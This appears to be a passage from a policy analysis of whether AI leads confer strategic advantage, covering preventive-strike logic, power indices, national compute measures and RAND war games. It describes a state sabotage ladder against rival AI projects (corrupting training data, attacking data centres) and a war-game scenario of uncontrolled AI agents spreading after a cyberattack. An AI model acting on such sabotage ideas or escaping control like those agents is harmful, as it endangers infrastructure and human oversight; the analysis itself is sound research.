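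Winter-Levy sees more risk of surprise in better analysis of data that a state already collects, because the state's ability to find launchers might improve quickly without its rival noticing. The rival can quickly put up netting to hide its launchers, but only once it realises that it needs to. Even if the rival noticed too late, the first state's president would have to risk the country's cities by relying on software that had never been tested in real conditions.

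### Why a state might attack first

Fear of a disarming strike could cause a war even if such a strike would never work. Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's AI centre, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a state could become less confident that it can retaliate if an enemy could reliably find its submarines.

Suppose leaders think there is a probability p that a rival's AI project will disarm their country, which would cost them L. A preventive attack would cost them C, including the risk of a wider war, and would stop the project with probability q. They gain by attacking if

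C < q × p × L

If L is 100, C is 20 and q is one half, the weaker side gains by attacking only if p is above 40 percent. If AI improves gradually, the weaker side has time to build decoys and disperse its forces, so p might be only 5 percent. The attack would then prevent an expected loss of 2.5, which is far less than C. Pruet and colleagues also conclude, without using these numbers, that the weaker side has little reason to attack if the benefits of AI arrive gradually and much more reason if they arrive abruptly.

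Leaders act on their own estimate of p, which may be badly wrong. Public claims that AI will bring total dominance could raise that estimate, whether or not the claims are true.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state under threat might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons against a rival's data centres and chip factories. It might hope to keep the war limited, since the rival would not want a nuclear exchange either. They think a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not know what superintelligence could do, cannot see the project or believe they can win the race themselves. In the last case, the race would be close enough that the leader might lose.

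But China might not want to attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China could let the United States reach advanced AI first, then copy the results and try to use them better. Attacking American laboratories would then destroy research that China hoped to steal. This strategy is more attractive if the gap stays at about four months, as it recently has for open models, than if the United States suddenly pulls away.

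### Deterring a monopoly by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of preventive attack to create stability by deterring any state from trying to monopolise superintelligence. They call this standoff, in which states threaten to sabotage any such attempt, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that the major powers are already in it and should acknowledge it.

The proposal's escalation ladder begins with states spying on AI companies. They could then secretly damage a training run, for example by corrupting its data or making chips fail more often. If that did not work, they could openly use software to attack cooling systems and power supplies, then bomb data centres. As a last resort, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

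To keep this from causing a larger war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments make the escalation ladder clear to one another, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. Governments should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. A buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and saboteurs could still reach it through insiders or software.

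States may find it hard to tell when to attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a training run for a dangerous model can look like one for a commercial product. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are so similar that checking an agreement would require intrusive access to a state's secrets. Katzke and Futerman disagree because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That might be true of a separate government project, but today private companies develop the strongest models and sell them to the public. Pruet and colleagues add that outsiders may be unable to see important discoveries made inside a small data centre.

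The threats may also fail to restrain the right state. Mueller notes that secret attacks are hard to trace, so a state that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation. It might sabotage projects that were not bids for monopoly. The victim could threaten to damage the attacker's AI in return, but a state that is losing the race may be willing to sacrifice its own project to stop the leader's. The victim would then have to threaten something worse, which could be less credible and more likely to start a war.

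Sabotage might only delay an AI project, because engineers can restart a damaged training run and store copies of a finished model in many places. The delay would still be useful if rivals used it to protect their nuclear forces.

A more basic objection, based on Fearon's argument, is that a nuclear power has much less reason to attack anyone's data centres if its ability to launch a second strike will survive advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that states would also fear a rival accidentally losing control of its AI, which nuclear weapons do not deter.

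Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement with inspections. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state, racing alone 3, a race between both 1, and restraint alone 0. The state then does better by holding back if its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same, and inspections could raise that likelihood. But if racing alone were worth 5, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did. The case for an agreement therefore depends on governments believing that even the winner of a race would be in danger, from war or from its own AI.

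### What advantage remains below the nuclear threshold

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. A state that led in AI could coerce many of the others without risking nuclear retaliation, although some have a nuclear-armed ally. It could also use its factories and software to win customers and allies, which would be valuable even if it never invaded anyone.

Nuclear powers can still lose territory that they do not consider worth a nuclear war. Fearon expects states that use AI well to gain or hold contested land, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. He also thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. The United States would then have to choose between accepting the loss and raising the risk of nuclear war. A conventional victory can therefore be valuable even between nuclear powers, because it leaves the loser with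 that choice.

If AI-assisted cyberattacks let both sides in a limited war penetrate each other's military networks, Fearon expects each to be less confident that a complicated operation will work, which might make both more cautious. If only one side can do this, it might disable the other's communications and targeting just as its own ships and aircraft attack, and gain a large but brief advantage.

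Using this advantage could be dangerous. Winter-Levy warns that anything resembling a cyberattack on nuclear command could cause escalation. If a state's conventional and nuclear forces share some satellites and communications, the state may not know which forces its enemy is trying to disable. An attack meant to win a battle at sea could then look like the start of a disarming strike.

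## Measures and tests that could tell the views apart

Analysts usually compare the power of states by counting resources and combining them into one number. Two such indices rank the United States and China in opposite order, and neither includes a direct measure of AI agents.

### The Composite Index of National Capability

The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) comes from the Correlates of War project, which American political scientists started in the 1960s to collect data on wars. It is the mean of a state's shares of the world total in six items:

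CINC = (population + urban population + iron and steel + energy + military spending + military personnel) / 6

The table applies the formula to approximate figures for 2024 from the United Nations, the World Steel Association, the Energy Institute and two institutes that track armed forces, SIPRI and the IISS. The personnel shares are the roughest, because governments count reserves and armed police differently.

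| Share of world total | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 4 percent | 17 percent |
| Urban population | 6 percent | 20 percent |
| Iron and steel production | 4 percent | 53 percent |
| Energy consumption | 15 percent | 27 percent |
| Military spending | 37 percent | 12 percent |
| Military personnel | 6 percent | 10 percent |
| CINC | 12 percent | 23 percent |

China scores almost twice as high as the United States. Much of its lead comes from steel, and without that item the scores would be 17 percent for China and 14 percent for the United States. Steel was a sensible measure of the ability to fight a war in 1914, but much of China's steel now goes into buildings.

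AI affects the index mainly through the energy data centres use. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year accounts for about 0.01 percent of the world's energy use, even after including losses in power stations. If the United States built fifty, its score would rise by about a tenth of a percentage point.

If an analyst adds computing power as a seventh item, using Segal's shares of GPU performance (75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China), China's lead almost disappears, with 22 percent against 21 percent for the United States. If the analyst counts computing power twice, the United States leads by 28 percent to 21. In choosing the weights, the analyst therefore assumes an answer to the question that the index is supposed to help settle.

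### Beckley's index

The political scientist Michael Beckley, in *The Power of Nations*, argues that gross measures such as population and GDP are misleading. He would subtract a country's liabilities from its assets, because a state that has to feed and police a huge population can't spend the same resources on competing with a rival. Few countries have good data on these liabilities, so he uses a simple substitute:

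power = GDP × GDP per head = GDP² / population

ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of Beckley's book, describes GDP per head as his proxy for military efficiency. The proxy makes some sense, since rich countries tend to have better-educated soldiers and maintain their equipment better, but it is a very crude measure of the skill that Biddle describes.

According to the World Bank, the United States had a GDP of $29.2 trillion in 2024, or $85,800 per head, and China had $18.7 trillion, or $13,300 per head. On Beckley's index, the United States leads by ten to one. Adjusted for China's lower prices, China's GDP is $38.2 trillion and the American lead falls to 2.4 to one. The 2.4-to-one ratio is probably better for comparing soldiers' pay and ships built at home, and the ten-to-one ratio for comparing what each country can import.

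The index also gives some strange results. At market exchange rates, Switzerland comes out about nine times as powerful as India, which has nuclear weapons and more than 150 times as many people. (Allowing for lower prices puts India ahead again.)

Beckley's index would respond to AI agents much more strongly than CINC would, though only after they raised output. If agents increased American GDP by 10 percent and the population stayed the same, the American score would rise by 21 percent. But a large oil discovery could have the same effect, so a rising score would not show that agents were responsible.

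### How well the indices pick winners

Beckley compared the indices on wars and disputes over the past two centuries and found that his matched the winner more often than CINC did. Two cases help explain why. On Angus Maddison's historical estimates for 1870, China's economy was nearly twice as large as Britain's, but Britain produced six times as much per head. Beckley's index therefore puts Britain ahead by about three to one, and Britain had recently beaten China in two wars. CINC put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States throughout the 1980s, shortly before the Soviet Union collapsed.

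*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) reports that the ratio of two states' CINC scores predicts how their disputes end barely better than guessing. A new measure, built from the same data with machine learning, improved on guessing by about ten times as much. CINC's equal weights therefore seem to be a large part of why it predicts poorly.

Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) covers only wars in which one side was far stronger in population and armed forces. The stronger side won 71 percent of these wars between 1800 and 1998, but only 45 percent of those after 1950. Arreguín-Toft attributes many of the upsets to strategy. When the weaker side used the opposite approach to its enemy's, such as guerrilla warfare against a conventional attack, it won 63 percent of the time. This supports the view that skill decides wars, although he classified the strategies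 after the wars ended.

There have been too few wars to rank similar indices with much confidence. Roughly 100 wars have been fought between states since 1816, and two sensible indices will predict the same winner in most of them. Suppose their predictions differ for 15 wars and Beckley's index is correct for 10 of those. If the two indices were equally accurate, Beckley's would still be correct for at least 10 about 15 percent of the time by chance.

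### Why a count of resources can't prove influence

States choose when to fight, which distorts the record of wars. If both sides can see that one is much stronger, the weaker one often gives way without a war. The wars that occur are disproportionately those in which the balance was unclear or something other than resources mattered.

Suppose the side with fewer resources gives way quietly in 60 of 100 disputes, the other 40 lead to war, and the side with more resources wins 24 of those wars. A study of wars alone would find that the side with more resources won 60 percent of the time, although it prevailed in 84 of the 100 disputes. Counting the quiet concessions can also overstate the effect of resources. A state may give way because it doesn't care much about the issue, and a historian could wrongly credit the other side's fleet or data centres.

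States that have one of these resources also tend to have others. The United States has more AI chips than any other country, but it also has the most expensive armed forces, many allies and the currency that most of the world trades in. If another government does what the United States wants, researchers cannot tell from chip counts which of these advantages was responsible.

### Measuring computing power for national use

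Pruet and colleagues want to know whether a country with ten times as much computing power as its adversary would make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace. The two measures they propose, National Inference Compute (a sustained rate of output) and Compute Mobilization Latency (the delay in redirecting chips), would help. Together they give the amount of AI work available in a crisis:

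AI work = National Inference Compute × (length of the crisis − Compute Mobilization Latency)

A lead in chips could be worth little in a sudden war but a great deal in a long one, because chips take time to redirect. Suppose the leader can produce five times as much output a day as its rival but needs 60 days to redirect its chips, while the rival needs only 10. The leader's chips would contribute nothing in a two-month crisis. Its total output would match the rival's after about 73 days and be more than four times as large after a year.

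Nobody appears to have published a national total for either measure. A government could estimate its own latency by asking companies to move a tenth of their chips to a test job and timing the move. Estimating a rival's latency would be much harder.

The best public data cover individual data centres. *AI Sovereignty and National Power*, the supplement to a study of national computing power, uses Epoch AI's list of 19 leading AI data centre projects. It drops eight because they lack figures for chips, power or cost. Ten of the remaining 11 are American and one is Chinese, an Alibaba site in Hebei province. The next table gives the totals.

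| | Ten American sites | One Chinese site | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | 2.8 million | 168,000 | 6 percent |
| Electric power | 4,211 megawatts | 474 megawatts | 10 percent |
| Capital cost | $128 billion | $15 billion | 11 percent |

China's share is nearly twice as large when measured by electricity or money as when measured by computing power, because the Alibaba site gets less computing from each megawatt and dollar. None of these figures is a national share, because the list omits smaller data centres and any that their owners have hidden. China may have more of both.

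A count of chips is also a poor measure of their useful output. *AI Sovereignty and National Power* assumes that chips used for running models operate at 40 percent of capacity. Waiting for data from memory can reduce the computing they deliver by 1 to 30 percent, and the paper assumes a loss of 10 percent. On these assumptions, a data centre delivers 36 percent of its theoretical capacity. A rival with the same memory losses, but with chips running at 80 percent of capacity, could match this output with half as many chips.

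Quality is also hard to specify. Pruet and colleagues point out that a model may fail a task when it reasons briefly but succeed when it has enough computing power to reason for longer. The same chips can therefore run many weak agents or a few strong ones, so a government would have to estimate National Inference Compute at several levels of quality. A country could lead in answering simple questions but trail in solving the hardest engineering problems.

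Ownership complicates the count further. *AI Sovereignty and National Power* proposes a score from 0 to 1 for the share of a country's computing power that comes from sources it controls. An American company's data centre in the Persian Gulf is hard to classify, because the host government could seize it and Iran could bomb it. Security also matters, because a rival that steals a model gets much of the benefit without owning the data centre that trained it.

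A better measure would subtract the harm agents do. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that the value of AI depends on how much of its benefit remains after accidents, misuse and disruption. Beckley makes a similar case for counting net resources. If a state runs twice as many agents as its rival but has to shut them down for half the year after security failures, it may gain no more from them than its rival does.

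Sytsma would also monitor how fast deployment grows, how much a state invests in hardware, and how much its models improve through use. All these measures could show that a state's capacity was growing, but not whether that capacity changed what a rival did.

### What war games can add

Governments can't repeat a crisis with different amounts of AI, so researchers sometimes use games. RAND's Infinite Potential exercises ask players to respond to an imagined crisis involving AGI. Rich Girven of RAND reported 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play by policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. RAND has since run hundreds, according to its page *"Day After" AGI Games*.

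A typical exercise lasts two hours and has two turns. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of 10 to 16 people who need no preparation. In the reported scenario, the players act as senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players hear about a crisis, discuss options and advise the president how to respond.

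*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. US intelligence first reports that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support. Players often recommended investment, looser energy rules and giving AI companies access to sensitive or classified data.

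Players who thought that AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive action, and would have bypassed the government's normal procedures to act quickly enough. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The players' recommendations thus depended on what they already believed about whether a lead in AI lasts, and they could not learn from the game who was right.

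In Robot Insurgency, the scenario that Smith and colleagues ran four times, a huge cyberattack hits the United States, and players learn in the second turn that uncontrolled AI agents caused it. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought the United States might be almost unable to respond effectively to a rogue AI because the agents had spread so far, but the designers had decided the extent of that spread before the game.

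Exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France show even more clearly that the result depends on the AI capability assumed. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the first turn, criminals misuse a government-backed AI model, so the ministers have some control over it. The second turn changes who can get good AI by introducing an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the ministers' control over the first model no longer helps them.

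CSIS's exercise also makes an assumption about how the opponent behaves. The AI agent that played Beijing had learned partly from more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Investigators can document only the operations they discover, so the agent may have learned too much from China's failures and too little from its most successful operations.

Girven writes that "the goal is not prediction but preparedness", and the exercises seem useful for that. For example, in *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) drew on ten runs of a scenario about AI and biological threats, with 119 players in all, to identify a need for better disease surveillance and early warning. The exercises are also decent evidence that officials who believe a decisive lead is possible may take dangerous risks to get or prevent one, whether or not they are right.

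Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning groups to two versions of the same scenario, one in which an AI lead lasts and one in which rivals catch up within months. They would need many groups, because each group makes one joint recommendation. If four of six groups chose an aggressive response in one version and two of six did in the other, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in the same direction about 28 percent of the time. RAND now runs enough games to improve on this, and Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends across larger numbers of runs. Even then, the results would show how people respond to an assumed advantage, not whether a real one exists.

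### Observations that would favour each view

The following table lists four things that could happen in the real world and would favour one of the views.

| Observation | View it favours | Who could observe it | Rival explanations to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with more compute get new weapons into use much sooner | AI agents decide | Government auditors and intelligence agencies | Simpler weapons, more money, less testing |
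| A rival makes concessions although the leader in AI has not built up its forces | AI agents decide | Diplomats, intelligence agencies and, later, historians | Sanctions, older military threats, a change of government |
| The side with larger stocks and more production wins although its enemy has better agents | Armed forces and industry decide | Defence ministries and researchers who count losses | Allies, geography, a stronger will to fight |
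| Armies with the same tools get very different results | Skill decides | Training centres and allied armies | Different enemies, terrain, numbers or data |

How much an observation should change someone's mind depends on how strongly each view predicts it:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if view A is right / chance if view B is right)

Excluding rival explanations makes an observation better evidence for one view over another. Suppose weapons programmes have a 60 percent chance of getting much faster if AI agents determine strategic advantage, and a 20 percent chance if industrial capacity does. Seeing faster programmes would then triple the odds of the agent view against the industry view. But suppose there is also a separate 50 percent chance, under either view, that governments speed up their programmes by ordering simpler weapons. The chances of faster programmes then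 rise to 80 and 60 percent, and the same observation raises the odds by only a third.

**Time from design to use.** Auditors such as GAO already publish how long American programmes take, which gives a good baseline of 11 years. Outsiders would have to estimate China's times from satellite images, first flights and parades. The comparison should cover similar weapons and countries that adopted similar reforms. If American missile programmes fell from 11 years to 7, and those of an ally with few chips fell from 11 to 9, agents could explain at most about two of the four years saved. A programme that starts now may not finish until the late 2030s. Analysts could get an earlier answer by timing the steps up to the first successful test, although agents might speed those up without shortening the rest.

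**Concessions without a build-up.** The clearest case would be a rival that conceded something it had recently refused to discuss, soon after an AI-enabled cyberattack or a demonstration of a new capability, with no new sanctions or movement of ships. Sulmeyer notes that cyberattacks with strategic effects have been rare, so even one or two such cases would be notable. They might be hard to find, because a government that gives in to a secret threat has good reason to hide it. Concessions made to keep buying American processors should be counted separately. They would show the value of controlling a scarce product, as with oil, but would not be evidence of what agents can do.

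A useful test of whether agents or production matters more needs a war in which one side leads in agents and the other in production. The Iran war can't provide it because the United States led in both. A war between the United States and China might. Researchers can instead learn something from changes within a war. If an army's hit rate jumps the week after a software update while its supply of drones stays the same, researchers can credit the software. If its losses rise whenever shells run short and fall when deliveries resume, as some accounts of Ukraine in 2024 suggest, stocks matter more. Armies already record much of this information, but they rarely publish it during a war.

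**Equal tools and unequal results.** This is the easiest of the four to test, because an army can run the experiment in peacetime. It could rate the skill of 40 battalions, give AI planning tools to a random half and have all of them fight the same mock enemy. Rating the battalions before the exercise keeps the results from influencing the ratings. Suppose the tools raise the success rate of skilled battalions from 60 to 80 percent, but raise the rate of less skilled ones only from 30 to 35 percent. The gap would widen, as Biddle's theory predicts for new weapons. If the less skilled battalions instead rose to 75 percent, the tools would be replacing skill, and a state with many agents would have less need of a well-trained army.
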